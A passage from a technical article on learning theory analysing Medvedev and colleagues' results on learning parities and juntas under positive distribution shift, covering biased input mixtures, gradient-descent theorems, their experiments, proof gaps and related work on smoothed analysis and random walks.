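Part of this disadvantage comes from using one bias for all support sizes. For a given $k$, the gap is largest when $\mu^2 = (k-1)/(k+1)$, or $\mu$ close to $1 - 1/k$. At $k = 5$ the best value is about 0.82, which would more than double the gap, to 0.074. The disadvantage is greater when $k$ is small and $d$ is large, because a bias suited to $k$ gives a gap of order $1/k$, while the common mixture gives one of order $1/d$. At $k = 25$ the best value is 0.961, so the case Medvedev and colleagues chose for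 their main experiment, $d = 50$ with half the coordinates relevant, is almost exactly the one that suits this mixture best.

### The forerunner

Malach and colleagues introduced the mixture of uniform inputs and inputs biased on all coordinates, but they trained and tested on the same distribution. They included the uniform inputs to make it easy to prove that kernel methods fail. In positive distribution shift, the uniform inputs are instead included because of what a network learns from biased data.

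Malach and colleagues gave each biased coordinate a mean of ½. The correlation of a relevant coordinate then halves with every coordinate added to the support. With equal shares, the correlation would be about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ at $k = 25$, so their theorem about gradient descent stays polynomial only for supports of about $\log d$ coordinates. Moving the mean towards 1 as $d$ grows removes this limit.

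Malach and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units, as well as the specially designed network of their theorem, on parities of size 7 over 128 coordinates. Over 20 runs per setting, the ordinary network learned the parity when some of the data were biased, while no kernel method with as many parameters could do much better than always outputting 0. Because the mixture contains uniform inputs, a network that is accurate on the mixture is also accurate on uniform inputs. These runs were therefore already examples of positive distribution shift, although Malach and colleagues did not describe them that way.

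### An algorithm that reads off the support

Theorem 4.3 of Medvedev and colleagues gives an explicit learning algorithm for the mixture:

1. For each coordinate $i$, compute the average of $x_i y$ over the training examples.
2. Take the midpoint between the smallest and the largest of these $d$ averages.
3. Output the parity of all the coordinates whose average is above the midpoint.

The midpoint rule has the advantage that the learner doesn't need to know $k$ or the noise rate. It works if every average is within $\Delta/4$ of its true value. The midpoint is then also off by less than $\Delta/4$, so it still separates the two groups. The proof uses

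$$m = \frac{64}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2d}{\epsilon}$$

examples, which is of order $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)/(1-2\eta)^2$, and the running time is about $d$ times as large. For $d = 50$, $k = 25$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ this comes to 2.7 million examples without noise, and to 4.3 million if 10% of the labels are wrong.

With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, the output is the parity itself, which is correct on every input. The result therefore holds for every target distribution, even though $D'$ does not depend on the target.

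The published rule fails when $S$ is empty or contains every coordinate. All $d$ correlations are then equal, so the midpoint separates the coordinates only by random errors in their averages, and the learner outputs the parity of an arbitrary subset. To fix this, the learner can use fresh examples to test the parity that the rule selected, the constant $+1$ and the parity of all the coordinates, then keep the candidate with the fewest errors. Two different parities disagree on half of the uniform inputs, so a wrong candidate errs on at least a quarter of noiseless training examples, and a few hundred fresh examples are enough to eliminate it.

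Averaging over all the examples also uses more of them than necessary. At $d = 50$, 37% of the biased inputs have exactly one −1, and the label of each such input shows whether that coordinate is relevant. A learner that kept only these inputs would need about 2,300 noiseless examples instead of 340,000. The averages matter because gradient descent computes them in its first step.

### Why half of the data stays uniform

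The explicit algorithm would do better without the uniform half. Training on $D_\mu$ alone doubles the two correlations to 0.375 and 0.346 and the gap between them to 0.029, so a quarter of the examples would suffice. The algorithm can do without the uniform examples because it always outputs a parity, which extends the pattern to inputs unlike any in the training data, whereas a network can output other functions.

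At $d = 50$, a biased input contains one −1 on average. Among 64 million biased examples, about three would contain ten −1s, and probably none would contain more. Uniform inputs contain 25 on average, and 99.9% of them have at least 15. A network trained only on biased data therefore gets no labelled examples of the kind of input it will be tested on.

Many functions other than the parity can fit the training data, and gradient descent determines which one the network learns instead. If two relevant coordinates are never both −1, for example, the function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ agrees with $x_1x_2$ on all the training data. But at $(-1, -1)$ it equals −3, while the parity is $+1$. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 15 coordinates, in which a small Transformer learned almost exactly this linear function. The degree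 of a function is the largest number of coordinates multiplied together in any of its terms, and the networks in that study tended to learn the lowest-degree function that fit the training data. The tendency was strong in Transformers and weaker in fully connected networks.

The same paper proves that, on inputs with at most $r$ −1s, exactly one function of degree at most $r$ agrees with a given parity. For $r = 1$ it is

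$$1 - k + \sum_{i \in S} x_i = 1 - 2j,$$

where $j$ is the number of −1s in $S$. This is $+1$ for $j = 0$ and −1 for $j = 1$, as it should be, and 74% of the biased inputs at $d = 50$ have at most one −1. But for every larger $j$ it is negative, so it labels almost all uniform inputs −1 and is wrong on half of them. Its average squared error on uniform inputs exceeds $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$, which is 576 for $k = 25$.

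*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* also trained fully connected networks on the parity of all 15 coordinates, with a limit on the number of −1s in the training inputs. Lowering the limit reduced the true parity's share of the learned function and increased the share of low-degree terms. Those experiments excluded inputs above the limit entirely, whereas $D_\mu$ only makes them extremely rare, but a training set of realistic size drawn from $D_\mu$ would effectively exclude them too. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* solves the problem by training on biased inputs first and uniform ones afterwards.

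In the mixture, the uniform half supplies the missing inputs throughout training, and by the factor-two bound, a model that is accurate on the mixture is also accurate on uniform inputs. The mixture also needs enough biased data. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that if the biased share is well below $d^{-3}$, training on the unordered mixture is roughly as hard as training on uniform data.

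### A theorem for gradient descent

A single gradient step on this mixture does not isolate the support as it did on the mixture built from $S$. If all input weights start at zero, the first step makes them proportional to the correlations, so the irrelevant weights end up 92% as large as the relevant ones. Theorem 4.5 of Medvedev and colleagues removes the irrelevant weights with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Its effect on a gradient step is soft thresholding,

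$$\rho_\lambda(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \lambda,\, 0),$$

which moves every value towards zero by $\lambda$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda$ to zero.

The theorem also replaces the uniform half of the training data with a slice-balanced distribution. To draw an input from it, one picks the number of −1s uniformly from $0, 1, \dots, d$ and then picks their positions at random. Like the biased half, this distribution does not depend on $S$ or $k$.

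An equivalent way to draw such an input makes its properties easier to see. Pick a number $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and then make each coordinate −1 with probability $p$, independently of the others. This description applies equally to any subset of the coordinates, so the number of −1s within $S$ is uniform on $0, \dots, k$, whatever $S$ is. For a fixed $p$, a product of $t$ coordinates has mean $(1-2p)^t$, so its overall mean is

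$$\int_0^1 (1 - 2p)^t\,dp = \begin{cases} 1/(t+1) & \text{if } t \text{ is even}, \\ 0 & \text{if } t \text{ is odd}. \end{cases}$$

For odd $k$, each relevant coordinate in the balanced half therefore has correlation $1/k$ with the label, and each irrelevant coordinate has correlation $1/(k+2)$. For even $k$, both correlations are zero, and all the signal comes from the biased half. This is why the theorem also holds for supports of even size, unlike the one for the mixture built from $S$.

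At $d = 50$ and $k = 25$, the correlations on the whole mixture are

$$\tfrac12\left(0.96^{24} + \tfrac{1}{25}\right) \approx 0.208 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12\left(0.96^{26} + \tfrac{1}{27}\right) \approx 0.192 .$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, thresholding leaves about 0.0077 on the relevant coordinates and nothing on the others. A step size of 130 then gives weights of size 1 on $S$ and 0 elsewhere. (The constants printed in the proof contain slips. The threshold omits a factor of ½ that the step size includes, and the correlations for the balanced half appear as $1/(k-1)$ and $1/(k+1)$. The argument survives both, because a suitable threshold exists whenever the two correlations differ.)

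The rest of the proof works as it does for the mixture built from $S$. The neurons depend on the input only through the sum over $S$, and SGD on the output weights produces the alternating signs.

The last step, which the mixture built from $S$ does not support, goes from a small average error to a correct answer on every input. The balanced half alone gives each of the $k + 1$ values of the sum a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2(k+1)}$, so if the average squared error is $\delta$, the squared error at any value is at most $2(k+1)\,\delta$. For $k = 25$, this bound is $52\delta$. Without noise, if $\delta$ is below 1/52, the output is less than 1 away from the parity everywhere, so it has the right sign on all $2^{50}$ inputs and the network is accurate on any target distribution. With noise, the output approximates $(1 - 2\eta)\chi_S(x)$, and $\delta$ has to be smaller by a factor of $(1-2\eta)^2$.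 The proof also has to allow for small errors in the first layer, since the learner estimates the correlations from a finite sample.

If the balanced half of the mixture were replaced with uniformly distributed inputs, $\delta$ would have to be below about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ to cover inputs whose 25 relevant coordinates are all −1.

The theorem depends on favourable conditions. The numbers of examples and steps are of the same order as in the theorem for the mixture built from $S$, including the factor $d^9$. Training must proceed one layer at a time, starting from input weights of exactly zero. The penalty and the step size depend on $k$, so the learner must know the size of the support.

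The learner must also know the noise rate fairly precisely. The two correlations differ by only about 8%, and noise shrinks both. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the larger one falls from 0.208 to 0.199, and the threshold of 0.2 erases every weight in the network. Since $D'$ depends on neither $k$ nor $\eta$, the learner could avoid this requirement by trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the predictor with the lowest error on fresh examples. The extra computation would be polynomial, but the method would no longer be a single run of gradient descent.

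### The experiment with an ordinary network

Medvedev and colleagues also trained a standard network on a parity of 25 out of 50 coordinates, with label noise of 0, 2% and 5%. The network had two layers, 1,024 hidden ReLU units and PyTorch's default random starting weights. They trained both layers together using SGD on the squared loss, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 64 new examples. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.01 or after a million steps. They repeated every run five times and measured the error on 8,192 uniform test inputs, enough to estimate it to within about a percentage point.

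With the mixture of uniform and biased inputs, the error on uniform inputs fell much faster than with uniform training data, at all three noise levels. A second comparison tested three training distributions after a million steps:

| Training inputs | Did the network learn the parity on uniform inputs? |
|---|---|
| All uniform | No |
| Half uniform, half with coordinates of mean 0.96 | Yes |
| All with coordinates of mean 0.96 | No |

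Biased data provide the signal about the support that uniform data lack, but they don't contain the right inputs. Errors on the two kinds of test data have different baselines, since always answering $+1$ is wrong on 50% of uniform inputs but only 32% of biased ones.

Medvedev and colleagues present the experiment as an empirical check of Theorem 4.5, but the two differ in almost every respect:

| | Theorem 4.5 | Experiment |
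|---|---|---|
| Second half of the training data | slice-balanced | uniform |
| Target distribution | any | uniform |
| Starting input weights | zero | random |
| Training | one layer at a time, with thresholding | both layers together, no thresholding |
| Knowledge of $k$ and $\eta$ | needed | not used |
| Examples for $d = 50$ | of order $d^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{15}$, times $1/\epsilon^3$ | at most $6.4 \times 10^7$ |

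A million batches of 64 contain 64 million examples. The theorem's factor of $d^9$ alone is 30 million times larger, and an excess error of 0.1 multiplies the bound by another thousand. The experiment is much closer to the explicit algorithm, using at most 24 times that algorithm's 2.7 million examples. The comparison with the theorem is rough because its constant is unspecified, but a proof that requires $10^{15}$ examples cannot explain why training succeeds with $10^8$.

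The theorem also doesn't explain how the ordinary network separates relevant from irrelevant coordinates. A batch of 64 examples estimates each correlation with a standard error of about 0.12, eight times the gap between the two groups. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the gap takes more than a thousand batches, so the network has to accumulate the signal over many steps. The network also has no threshold to remove the irrelevant weights.

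One plausible explanation is that the network first learns that inputs with few −1s have the label $+1$ more often. Once its output accounts for this, the remaining error is no longer correlated with the irrelevant coordinates, because they are independent of the label within the biased half. It still has a correlation of about 0.015 with the relevant coordinates. Nobody has tested whether this happens in the experiment.

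The experiment is good evidence that a standard network can use the mixture, and the researchers report that other batch sizes and learning rates made no significant qualitative difference. But it covers only one dimension and one support size, for which this bias is nearly ideal. It doesn't show how the amount of training needed grows for dense parities, or test the claim about arbitrary targets. Among 64 million examples from this mixture, only about 25 have at least 24 of the 25 relevant coordinates equal to −1, so the network may well be unreliable on a target where such inputs are common.

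For sparse parities, Medvedev and colleagues did vary the dimension. They trained a four-layer network on parities of five coordinates and counted the examples it needed to come within one percentage point of the lowest possible error. The network needed markedly fewer examples from the mixture than from uniform data. The comparison includes only runs that converged within a million steps, and it includes none of the runs on noisy uniform data.

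## Randomly chosen biases and functions of a few variables

A parity is determined by its support. A $k$-junta is any function from $\{\pm1\}^d$ to $\{\pm1\}$ that depends on at most $k$ of its inputs, so the learner must find both the relevant coordinates and the rule that combines them. Since parities of size $k$ are $k$-juntas, juntas are at least as hard to learn from uniform data. The fastest algorithm cited in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) takes about $d^{0.6k}$ steps, compared with $d^k$ for trying every support.

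The $k$ relevant coordinates have $2^k$ possible settings, and the label can be anything in each, so under any training distribution a learner needs on the order of $2^k$ examples, even if it knows which coordinates are relevant. An algorithm for learning juntas therefore counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in $d$ and $2^k$, which is polynomial in $d$ alone if $k$ is about $\log d$.

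### A common bias can hide a relevant coordinate

For any coordinate $i$, we can write $f(x) = x_i\,g_i(x) + h_i(x)$, where neither $g_i$ nor $h_i$ involves $x_i$. If the coordinates are independent with means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_d$, the covariance of $x_i$ with the label is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i f] - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\,\mathbb{E}[f] = (1 - \mu_i^2)\,\mathbb{E}[g_i].$$

We call $\mathbb{E}[g_i]$ the signal of coordinate $i$. It is zero for an irrelevant coordinate, and for a relevant one we get it by replacing each coordinate in $g_i$ with its mean. In a parity with common bias $\mu$, every relevant coordinate has signal $\mu^{k-1}$, so any nonzero bias reveals the whole support.

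Other juntas are less cooperative. The function

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\,x_1(1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_2x_3)$$

equals $x_1$, except that the sign flips when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both $-1$. With a common bias $\mu$, the signal of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12(1 + 2\mu - \mu^2)$, and the signal of $x_2$ and of $x_3$ is $\tfrac12(\mu - \mu^2)$:

| Common bias $\mu$ | Signal of $x_1$ | Signal of $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
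| $1 - \sqrt2 \approx -0.414$ | 0 | −0.293 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Uniform inputs reveal $x_1$ but hide the other two variables, while a bias of $1 - \sqrt2$ reveals those two and hides $x_1$. A bias of 0.5 reveals all three, but it may hide variables of another junta.

Arpe and Mossel (2008), in *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One*, showed how a learner can proceed when only some of the relevant coordinates have a signal. Once it has found one relevant coordinate, it can fix that coordinate's value and search again. For example, at $\mu = 1 - \sqrt2$ it finds $x_2$ first. Among the examples with $x_2 = +1$, the function is $x_1$, so $x_1$ has a signal of 1.

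This works as long as at least one relevant coordinate is visible at each stage, and Arpe and Mossel proved that $k$ different common biases guarantee this. The mean of $f$ under a common bias $\mu$ is a polynomial in $\mu$ of degree at most $k$, and its derivative is the sum of all the signals. At $\mu = 1$ every coordinate is $+1$, so the mean is $1$ or $-1$. If the polynomial were constant, the mean would also be $1$ or $-1$ at $\mu = 0$, which is possible only if $f$ is constant. So if $f$ is not constant, the derivative has at most $k - 1$ roots, and some signal is nonzero at at least one of the $k$ biases. With only $t < k$ biases, their algorithm has to examine groups of coordinates, and the running time rises to about $d^{k/t}$.

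### A fixed mixture of $k$ biases

Arpe and Mossel gave the learner separate access to each distribution. Theorem 4.6 of Medvedev and colleagues puts them into one training distribution, which does not depend on $f$, and so places juntas in D-DS-PAC. It is an equal mixture of $k$ distributions, each with a common bias

$$\nu_r = \tfrac12\cos\frac{(2r-1)\pi}{2k}, \qquad r = 1, \dots, k.$$

For $k = 3$ the biases are about 0.433, 0 and −0.433. These are Chebyshev nodes, a standard choice of points for reconstructing a polynomial from its values without greatly amplifying errors.

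The learner uses correlational statistical queries, which are restricted to averages of the form $\varphi(x)\,y$. It can estimate averages for component $r$ alone by weighting each example with the probability that it came from that component. From these averages it computes the signal of coordinate $i$ at each of the $k$ biases. The signal is a polynomial of degree at most $k - 1$ in the bias, so $k$ values determine it. The learner keeps the coordinates whose polynomial is not zero, then determines the label for each setting of those coordinates with one more query.

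This takes $k + dk + 2^k$ queries. For $d = 50$ and $k = 7$, that is 485 queries, compared with about 100 million possible supports. The tolerance in the theorem is of order $(1-2\eta)2^{-k}$, which the detailed version in the appendix reduces by a factor of $\log k$. Since the output is the junta itself, the result holds for every target distribution.

The proof has a gap, because it assumes that the polynomial of a relevant coordinate is never identically zero. Consider a selector, which returns $x_1$ if $x_3 = +1$ and $x_2$ if $x_3 = -1$:

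$$f(x) = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 - x_2x_3).$$

The signal of $x_3$ is $\tfrac12(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$. With a common bias it is always zero, because the function's average output is the same whether it returns $x_1$ or $x_2$. The published algorithm would therefore keep only $x_1$ and $x_2$. When these differ, the correct output depends on $x_3$, which the algorithm has dropped, so it is wrong on a quarter of uniform inputs.

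Arpe and Mossel's method of fixing coordinates closes the gap without changing the training distribution. With $x_1$ fixed at $+1$, the signal of $x_3$ becomes $\tfrac12(1 - \mu)$. In their analysis, the learner repeats the search at most $k2^k$ times. The tolerance also has to be smaller than stated, because the proof compares errors in a polynomial's values with the size of its coefficients, and a polynomial with a coefficient of $2^{-k}$ can have much smaller values between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. A tolerance of $c^{-k}$ for some larger constant $c$ is enough for both corrections, so the complexity is still polynomial in $d$ and $2^k$.

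### Drawing the biases at random

The alternative is to give each coordinate its own bias, chosen at random. Medvedev and colleagues call the corresponding notion randomized distribution-shift PAC learning, or R-DS-PAC. A class $H$ is R-DS-PAC learnable if there is a learning rule $A$ such that, for every target distribution $D$, some meta-distribution $M_D$ over training distributions satisfies

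$$\mathbb{E}_{D' \sim M_D}\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim (D',f)^{m(\epsilon)}}\left[L_{D,f}(A(S'))\right] \leq L_{D,f}(H) + \epsilon$$

for every $f$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, with $A$ running in time $T(\epsilon)$. The meta-distribution may depend on $D$ and the class but not on $f$. One draw of $D'$ then supplies the entire training set. D-DS-PAC is the special case in which $M_D$ always yields the same $D'$.

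A fixed $D'$ has to work for every function in the class, whereas a random one only has to work for each function on most draws. For the selector, suppose the biases are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The signal of $x_3$ is then nonzero with probability 1, but its absolute value is below 0.05 on about 10% of draws.

No fixed list of biases works as well for all selectors at once. Among 50 numbers between −1 and 1, some two are within 2/49 of each other, so if a selector chooses between the coordinates with those biases, the coordinate that makes the choice has a signal of at most 1/49. A selector can also choose between two products of three coordinates. At $d = 50$ there are 19,600 such products, so two have means within about 0.0001 of each other, and the signal is at most 0.00005. For $k$-juntas of this kind, the smallest signal falls at least as fast as $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, and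 detecting it directly takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples. Drawing the biases at random avoids this because the function is chosen before anyone knows which biases nearly coincide.

All the training examples must come from the same draw of the biases. If the biases were redrawn for each example, the coordinates would be independent fair coin flips, and the training data would be exactly uniform. Mixing all the possible draws together therefore cannot replace the random choice of biases.

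*Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves a general bound on the probability that randomly drawn biases leave a coordinate with a weak signal. Suppose the biases are uniform between $-c$ and $c$, with $c \leq 3/4$, and define a coordinate's influence as the probability that flipping it changes the label of a uniform input. After rescaling by the coordinate's standard deviation, the signal is smaller than $\epsilon\,c^{k-1}$ times the square root of the influence with probability at most of order $\epsilon^{1/k}$. The proof uses the fact that the signal is a polynomial in the biases, together with a theorem that such polynomials are rarely close to zero.

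For fixed $k$ this bound does not depend on $d$, but it weakens quickly as $k$ grows. In a parity of seven coordinates, each coordinate's signal is the product of the other six biases. Even if these biases range over the whole interval from −1 to 1, the median size of the product is about 0.003, and each further coordinate divides it by about 2.7.

### What a random shift does for gradient descent

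Cornacchia and colleagues first studied a continuous problem with Gaussian inputs $x$ and labels $f(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a hidden direction. Gradient descent finds $w$ easily if $f$ has a linear component under the Gaussian distribution. The function $f(z) = (z^3 - 3z)/\sqrt6$ has none, so online SGD needs about $d^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. If the mean of the inputs has a non-zero component $\mu$ along $w$, the linear component becomes $3\mu^2/\sqrt6$, or about 0.31 at $\mu = 0.5$.

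They proved that a random mean has this effect for a broad class of functions, and that about $d\ln^2 d$ examples are then enough when $f$ is known. Their algorithm uses shifted inputs to find the approximate direction and unshifted ones to refine it. It succeeds with probability just under one half, because the random starting direction must point to the correct side.

Their Theorem 5 covers layerwise training of a two-layer ReLU network on functions of $k$ binary inputs with random biases. If $k$ and the range $c$ of the biases are constants, about $d^2$ examples are enough for any such function. As $c$ shrinks, this number grows as a power of $1/c$, with an exponent that increases with $k$. Eventually there is no advantage over uniform data, where the worst functions need about $d^{k-1}$ examples.

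Their experiment used the real-valued function $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ and a network of 512 hidden units. On uniform inputs, only $x_1$ has a signal, so the test error fell quickly at first and then stalled. Wider ranges of bias shortened the plateaus and made training time grow more slowly as $d$ increased from 50 to 175.

In Theorem 5 the network is accurate on the same biased distribution that it trained on. Theorem 4.8 of Medvedev and colleagues adds label noise and moves the guarantee to uniform inputs. Its meta-distribution draws a vector $\mu$ uniformly from $[-1,1]^d$, and then

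$$D' = \tfrac12 D_\mu + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Unif}(\{\pm1\}^d),$$

where coordinate $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ under $D_\mu$. As in the mixtures for parities, the uniform half ties accuracy in training to accuracy on the target.

The uniform half also complicates the first gradient step, because $D'$ is no longer a product distribution and its coordinates are correlated with each other. The theorem deals with this through the covariance loss, which for a network output $N(x)$ and an average training label $\bar y$ is

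$$(1 - 2y\bar y)\,\max(0,\, 1 - y\,N(x)).$$

When the network outputs zero, the first step on coordinate $j$ is proportional to the average of $x_jy$ minus $2\bar y$ times the average of $x_j$. Suppose $x_j$ is irrelevant and $f$ has mean zero on uniform inputs and mean $a$ under $D_\mu$. Without noise, the first term is $\tfrac12\mu_ja$ and the second is $2 \cdot \tfrac12a \cdot \tfrac12\mu_j = \tfrac12\mu_ja$, so they cancel. The irrelevant weights therefore stay at zero, up to sampling error, without the thresholding that the theorem for parities required.

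The relevant weights differ from one another, which helps the second layer fit a general junta. Equal weights were enough for parities, because the label depends only on the number of −1s in the support. For a general junta, the network has to distinguish all $2^k$ settings of the relevant coordinates. For almost every draw of the random biases, the weighted sum of these coordinates takes a different value for each setting. One can then sort these values in increasing order and place one neuron's threshold before each, so that each neuron corrects the output at one more value. Training the output weights finds a combination that is nearly as good or better.

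### Where Theorem 4.8 stops

The cancellation works only for balanced functions, those with mean zero on uniform inputs. If the mean is $a_0$, each irrelevant coordinate keeps a weight proportional to $\mu_ja_0$. The theorem in the main text is stated for all juntas, but the formal version in the appendix covers only balanced ones, which make up about 7% of the functions of seven given variables. The target distribution must also be uniform, whereas the algorithm for the fixed mixture works for any target distribution.

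With noisy labels, the error bound is $C_k(\eta + \epsilon^{c_k})$, where the constants $C_k$ and $c_k$ depend only on $k$. R-DS-PAC requires an error that approaches $\eta$. If $C_k$ were 10, label noise of 5% would make the bound at least 50%, which is no better than guessing. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds only up to a multiplicative constant. The result therefore meets the definition only for noiseless labels.

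The number of examples grows almost linearly with $d$ for fixed $k$ and $\epsilon$, but the dependence on accuracy is steep. The proof allows a probability of order $\epsilon^{1/(k+1)}$ that the $2^k$ values are closer together than order $\epsilon$, and the network needs width at least of order $1/\epsilon$ to place thresholds between them. For $k = 7$ and a 1% chance of a bad draw, this means $\epsilon = 10^{-16}$ and $10^{16}$ neurons, ignoring constants. The published argument also leaves an error term of order $\epsilon^{-2}/\sqrt{\log d}$, which is small only for astronomically large $d$. A larger first batch, still of polynomial size, would remove that term.

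### Experiments on seven and nine variables

Medvedev and colleagues tested ordinary networks on the functions

$$f_k(x) = \tfrac12\,x_1x_2\cdots x_{k-2}\,(1 + x_{k-1} + x_k - x_{k-1}x_k)$$

for $k = 7$ and $k = 9$. These are parities of five and seven coordinates whose sign flips when two further coordinates are both −1. On uniform inputs, no product of fewer than $k - 2$ coordinates is correlated with the label. They used the same two-layer network, training procedure and noise rates as for the parity of 25 coordinates, and each of the five repetitions drew new biases from $[-1,1]^d$.

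With $f_9$ and $d = 50$, the error on uniform test inputs fell much faster with the half-biased mixture than with uniform training data, at all three noise rates. The plotted runs last 100,000 steps, or 6.4 million examples. For $f_7$, the experiments varied $d$ and measured how many examples were needed to come within one percentage point of the lowest possible error. The advantage of the mixture grew with the dimension, as the theory suggests. The smallest informative product in $f_7$ has five coordinates. If the number of examples needed on uniform data grows as it does for parities of size five, it is about $d^4$, and doubling $d$ multiplies it by 16. The growth in Theorem 4.8 is nearly linear.

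A four-layer network gave the same ranking on both functions. When it trained on uniform data, some runs with noisy labels learned faster than runs without noise, and nobody has explained why. The mixture was still faster and more reliable at every noise level.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem in one respect, because a network of modest width succeeded with the ordinary squared loss and noisy labels. But both functions are balanced and closely related to parities, and five random draws of the biases are too few to show how often an unlucky draw prevents learning.

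### Small perturbations and large shifts

The idea that random biases make juntas easy is older than positive distribution shift and comes from smoothed analysis. Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case. An adversary chooses the input, which is then slightly perturbed at random, and the algorithm has to do well on average over the perturbation. In learning, the perturbation applies to the distribution of the inputs.

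Kalai and Teng (2008), in *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions*, gave an algorithm that learns decision trees of polynomial size when, for example, each bit is 1 with a probability drawn at random between 0.49 and 0.51. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (2019) showed that ID3, a practical algorithm, learns juntas under such random biases. ID3 grows a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the data on the coordinate most informative about the label, and random biases ensure that relevant coordinates are informative. The paper also conjectured that ID3 learns every decision tree of depth $k$, which may involve far more than $k$ variables. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) refuted this conjecture.

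Chandrasekaran and Klivans extended the result for juntas to inputs whose coordinates depend on each other. An irrelevant coordinate can then correlate with the label because it correlates with a relevant one. Their algorithm removes this effect by comparing only examples that agree on the coordinate's direct neighbours in the network of dependencies.

Smoothed analysis is used to study whether hard distributions are rare, so the learner's training and test examples both come from the perturbed distribution. Positive distribution shift keeps the original target, so the change can be large. The size of the change greatly affects how many examples the learner needs. Probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51 correspond to biases of at most 0.02, so the signal in a parity of five coordinates is at most $0.02^4$, or 0.00000016. Detecting it takes on the order of $10^{13}$ examples. With biases of 0.5,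 the signal is 0.0625 and a few thousand examples are enough.

The choice of test distribution matters less for algorithms that recover the junta exactly, such as Chandrasekaran and Klivans's, than for networks trained on biased inputs.

### Random walks without biased inputs

Randomness can also help while leaving each input uniformly distributed. In a random walk on $\{\pm1\}^d$, each input differs from the previous one in at most one randomly chosen coordinate. If the label changes, the flipped coordinate must be relevant. For a noiseless parity of five out of 50 coordinates, it takes about 114 flips on average to identify all five.

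Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, proved that gradient descent can use this information. Their loss compares the change in the network's output between consecutive inputs with the change in the label. With this loss, a two-layer network trained layer by layer learns juntas from a number of steps almost linear in $d$, for any fixed $k$. They also proved that standard losses, which compare one output with one label, do not give this advantage when batches are large, because averaging over a long stretch of the walk makes the data look uniform.

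In their experiments, a four-layer network learned $f_7$ at $d = 50$ from such a walk, but not from independent uniform inputs. Those runs used batches of a single example, which the negative theorem does not cover. At this batch size, training with the ordinary squared loss also learned a parity of five coordinates from the walk, sometimes faster than training with the specialised loss.

Medvedev and colleagues treat learning from random walks as a special case of R-DS-PAC, since one can draw the walk first and let $D'$ be uniform over the inputs it visits. Independent draws from $D'$ lose the order of the steps. An algorithm can partly recover that order by looking for pairs of inputs that differ in one coordinate, but a loss defined on consecutive examples cannot. The connection also covers labels that no junta fits exactly. For such labels, *Agnostically Learning Juntas from Random Walks*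 (2008) gave an algorithm whose error is close to that of the best junta, and which runs in time polynomial in $d$ for fixed $k$ and accuracy.

### Whether gradient descent needs the random draw

Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether SGD on a neural network can D-DS-PAC learn juntas, which means learning them with one training distribution fixed in advance. The question is about ordinary networks, since a specially constructed one could simulate the query algorithm for the fixed mixture.

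That algorithm can weight examples by the component they probably came from, whereas a gradient step averages over all of them. The Chebyshev nodes are symmetric around zero, so for a parity of even size the contributions of positive and negative biases cancel. If all input weights start at zero, the first gradient step on that mixture therefore does not identify any relevant coordinates. Using only positive biases would avoid this cancellation but would not help with selectors, because under any training distribution that treats the coordinates alike, the third coordinate of a selector has exactly the same correlation with the label as an irrelevant one. A fixed product distribution that treats the coordinates differently has the problem of near-coincidences between biases.

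These obstacles concern the first gradient step, when the network identifies the support in the existing proofs. Training that continues to adjust the first layer may overcome them. For instance, once a network's output depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$, the remaining error of the selector contains the products $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$, and the network could detect $x_3$ from those. A positive answer would probably require analysing many such steps for every junta, while a negative answer would have to rule out all fixed training distributions, including ones far more complicated than mixtures of biased coins.

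## Equivalence with queries fixed in advance, and the limit at circuits

In a membership query, the learner picks an input and requests its label. This kind of access made PQ learning of halfspaces efficient. When someone chooses $D'$ without knowing $f$, the training inputs amount to membership queries fixed before any labels are seen, a restricted form that learning theory has long studied. Medvedev and colleagues prove that R-DS-PAC, in which $D'$ is drawn at random without knowledge of $f$, is as powerful as learning with queries fixed in advance. Older algorithms and hardness results for such queries therefore also apply to positive distribution shift.

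### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A learner that sees each answer before it asks the next question is adaptive. Suppose it knows that a function of four bits has the form

$$x_1 \;g_1\; (x_2 \;g_2\; (x_3 \;g_3\; x_4)),$$

where each $g_i$ is either AND or OR. It can find the first gate by setting $x_1 = 1$ and the other bits to 0, because the result is 0 for AND and 1 for OR. To test the second gate, it must give $x_1$ the value that does not decide the outcome, which is 1 if the first gate is AND and 0 if it is OR. For $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR ($x_3$ AND $x_4$)), the questions are these:

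| Question | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | $g_1$ is AND, so $x_1$ stays 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | $g_2$ is OR, so $x_2$ becomes 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | $g_3$ is AND |

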